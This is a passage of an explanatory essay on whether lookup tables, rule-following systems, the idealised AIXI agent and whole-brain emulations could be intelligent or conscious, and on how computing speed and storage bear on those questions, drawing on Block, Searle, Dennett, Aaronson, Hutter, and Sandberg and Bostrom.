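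### Whether the table would be intelligent

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted the table's entries in more detail. He let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and found about 10^367 possible messages per turn. For a 50-turn conversation, he put the total at about 10^17,500 entries. (His own figures multiply to 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) He warned readers not to expect growing computer power to make such a table feasible.

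McDermott, a computer scientist, also questioned whether the table would lack intelligence. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. Programmers sometimes speed up software by replacing a repeated step with several consecutive copies of its instructions. McDermott showed that, for a conversation of limited length, a series of such changes would turn the Aunt Bertha program into Block's table without altering its replies. He could find no point in the series at which the program would stop being intelligent, so he concluded that nobody can simply assume the table is unintelligent.

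This argument is not fully convincing, because many small changes can together remove something that no single change removes, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Filling in the table also means working out what Aunt Bertha would say in every possible conversation, which looks much like running the original program in advance. McDermott ruled out a table written by actors because it would only pass on their thoughts after a delay, and a critic could object to a table made from a program for the same reason.

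*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's use of language, not its internal workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, needs much less storage than Block's table. Searle imagined himself in a room with English rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which refer only to the characters' shapes, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that following a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

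According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's argument rests on the claims that brains cause minds and that "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics". Syntax means rules about the shapes of symbols, and semantics means what the symbols stand for. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

A modern version of Searle's Chinese room could be stocked, but a person would be far too slow to operate it. Printed at 2,000 numbers a page, the reference model's trillion weights would fill a million 500-page books. One token takes 2 × 10^12 operations, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 63,000 years to produce one short word. Searle's argument does not depend on that delay, because if following rules about shapes cannot produce understanding, following them a trillion times faster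 cannot either.

In *Fast Thinking* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that speed matters because a mind has to keep up with the world around it. A creature that took a year to recognise a predator would not be intelligent in any practical sense, however good its reasoning was. On this view, Searle's Chinese room misleads people because it makes them imagine a process far too slow to be a mind.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in 1990. Waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light. This does not disprove the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves, because the magnet would have to move back and forth about 5 × 10^14 times a second to produce visible light. Likewise, a person shuffling symbols by hand may be a poor test of whether computation can produce understanding. Searle replied that physics explains how waves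 cause light, whereas symbols have no comparable power to cause anything.

Dennett's argument is convincing about ability but less so about understanding, since a mathematician who spent a thousand years on a proof could still understand it. Fast hardware would meet Dennett's requirement for speed without answering Searle. Chips already run language models faster than people can talk, and Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for understanding would apply to them just as it does to the Chinese room.

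### Adding by table and adding by rule

A common answer to Searle, called the systems reply, is that the person in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the rules, does. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and still would not understand Chinese.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque tested this response on a simpler task. Someone who cannot add sits in a room with a book and must return the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book could be a giant table with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter would have ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels, with the sum printed at the last level.

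A person could use a book that lists the answers to addition problems without learning anything about addition, but the book would have 10^200 entries and could not exist. A book small enough to exist would have to give a method, such as adding the digits column by column and carrying. Anyone who memorised that book would have learned to add. Levesque concluded that Searle cannot simply assume that a person could memorise the rules for a complex task without gaining the relevant understanding. Searle could still reply that someone might follow the rules for adding numerals without knowing what numbers are.

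Molecular storage would weaken Levesque's argument, but only for sums of very few numbers. At one bit per cubic ångström, a table of every sum of two ten-digit numbers would fit in a cube 1.5 millimetres wide. A machine could then look up the answers, so correct answers would not prove that it could add. The cube would need to be about 3.3 metres wide for three numbers, 7 kilometres wide for four, and larger than the Earth for five.

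*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) made a more general case that efficiency matters. Philosophers had paid much more attention to whether a computer could solve a problem than to how long it would take. Aaronson argued that some differences in time or storage are so large that they amount to differences in kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

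A computer could find any proof up to 1,000 bits long by trying all 2^1000 strings of bits, but the universe would decay before it finished. In a 1956 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel noted that a machine could take over most of a mathematician's reasoning if the time it needed to find a proof grew only in proportion to the proof's length, or to the square of that length. Both machines can solve the same problems in principle, but only the fast one seems to have anything like a mathematician's grasp of the subject. A trillion times more computing would hardly change this, since it would let the slow machine search for proofs only 40 bits longer.

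Efficiency is good evidence that a machine is not relying on a giant table, but it is not a complete test of understanding. Block considered requiring intelligent systems to avoid exponential growth, but he objected that the human brain might use methods whose resource needs grow exponentially and get by because everyday problems are short. People would then fail the test. Aaronson acknowledged that a method whose running time grows exponentially but very slowly can be faster in practice than one formally classed as efficient. A pocket calculator also adds efficiently, and few people would say that it understands numbers.

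### An ideal agent with unlimited computing

Other researchers have assumed unlimited computing in order to define intelligence. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an imaginary agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible in a world it knows nothing about. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far.
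2. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^-L, so shorter explanations count for more.
3. It works out the expected reward of every possible plan, using these weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and starts again.

Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program is correct, going left earns 1 point and going right earns nothing. If the longer one is correct, going left earns nothing and going right earns 10 points. The expected reward is 0.89 points for going left and 1.11 for going right, so AIXI goes right, even though the shorter program is much more likely to be correct.

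AIXI helps separate the problems that computing could solve from those it could not. Even with unlimited computing, the agent has to wait for observations, and someone has to choose its rewards. Its behavior also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of each explanation. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language could make AIXI assign such a high probability to exploration ending in disaster that it would never try anything new.

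No computer could run AIXI, however fast it was or however much memory it had. AIXI uses every program that fits the evidence, which requires determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can always determine this. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

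Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It is limited to programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per turn, and it needs roughly t × 2^l steps to choose an action. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence of text, Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would need more than 10^250 seconds per action, even if each program took only one step. The limits also make the agent less general, because it can't use any strategy that needs a longer program or more time.

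In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a practical approximation of AIXI that gives up much more. It replaces the set of all programs with simple predictors that use a fixed number of recent events, and it samples possible futures at random instead of examining every plan. It learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. But unlike AIXI, it could not learn patterns that depended on events further back than its predictors covered. More computing power would let it use more past events and sample more futures, but would not make it equivalent to AIXI.

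### Copying a brain

Supporters of whole-brain emulation want to scan a particular brain in enough detail to build a working computer model of it, which would avoid the need to design a mind. According to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), this would require a scanner, a way to turn the scans into a model, and a computer able to run the model.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to copy a particular brain at several levels of detail. Their figures are higher than most of the brain estimates given earlier, because copying a brain may take more computing than matching what it can do. The table shows how much power each level would need, assuming that one rod-logic instruction is equivalent to one FLOP.

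| What the model includes | FLOP/s | Power on 2026 AI hardware | Power with rod logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between nerve cells | 10^18 | 1 megawatt | 100 watts |
| Electrical activity within each cell | 10^22 | 10 gigawatts | 1 megawatt |
| Cell chemistry as well | 10^25 | 10 terawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Movements of single molecules | 10^43 | 10^31 watts | 10^27 watts |

If a model of the brain only has to include signals between nerve cells, developers already have the hardware to run it, since about 1,000 Nvidia H100s could do so at their peak speed. If it also has to include cell chemistry, running it on today's hardware would take three times the world's electricity, and molecular computers would make it possible, though expensive. Modelling every molecule would take more power than the Sun gives off, even with rod logic.

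Abundant computing would do little to speed up brain scanning. At the resolution Sandberg and Bostrom suggested, about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, a 1.4-litre brain contains about 10^21 points. Molecular storage could hold one byte for each point in a cube two millimetres wide, but a microscope that recorded a billion points a second would need about 35,000 years to scan them all. Tens of thousands of microscopes could finish in a year or so, but someone would have to build and run them.

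Turning the scans into a model is also difficult. A picture of a synapse shows its location and size, but not exactly how strongly it passes on signals or how it changes with learning, which researchers would have to measure in living cells. Extra computing could help them process the images and try out many possible models, but it could not supply the missing measurements. In reply to Kokotajlo, Shah raised the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers published a map of the connections between its few nerve cells in 1986, but decades of cheap computing did not produce a convincing emulation.

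### Whether a faster machine would feel anything

A perfect emulation of a person would probably do whatever the person could do, but philosophers disagree about whether it would be conscious. Block considered a machine that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. He thought it would only be imitating someone doing philosophy. Unlike Block's table, this machine would not need exponentially more storage for a longer conversation, so Shieber's argument about size does not rule it out. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that a similar claim, about a robot that simulates a person's psychology, had gone too far.

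Searle thought that no simulation would be enough to produce consciousness, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on how a system's parts interact rather than on what the parts are made of, would expect an accurate emulation to be conscious. They can reply that a simulated calculation, unlike a simulated storm, is a real calculation. Neither side's argument depends on the computer's storage or speed.

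The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a passage from three centuries ago in which the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A person who walked in would find only parts that push one another, and nothing that could explain a perception. If Leibniz was right, shrinking the parts to the size of molecules would not explain perception either. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would also see only cells and chemicals, so failing to see a perception does not show that none is there.

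Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. Consciousness would therefore depend on a computer's hardware, but not on the amount of it. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have argued that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, while a machine whose physical parts were connected like a brain's might be conscious. If they are right, a molecular computer with the layout of an ordinary chip would be no more conscious than the chip, however fast it was. The theory is highly controversial, and many researchers reject it.

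More hardware could still increase the number of conscious machines. A litre of rod logic executing 10^24 instructions a second could run a million emulations that model only the signals between nerve cells, or 100 that also model the electrical activity within each cell. If functionalists are right, each emulation could be a person able to suffer, whereas on Searle's view none would feel anything.
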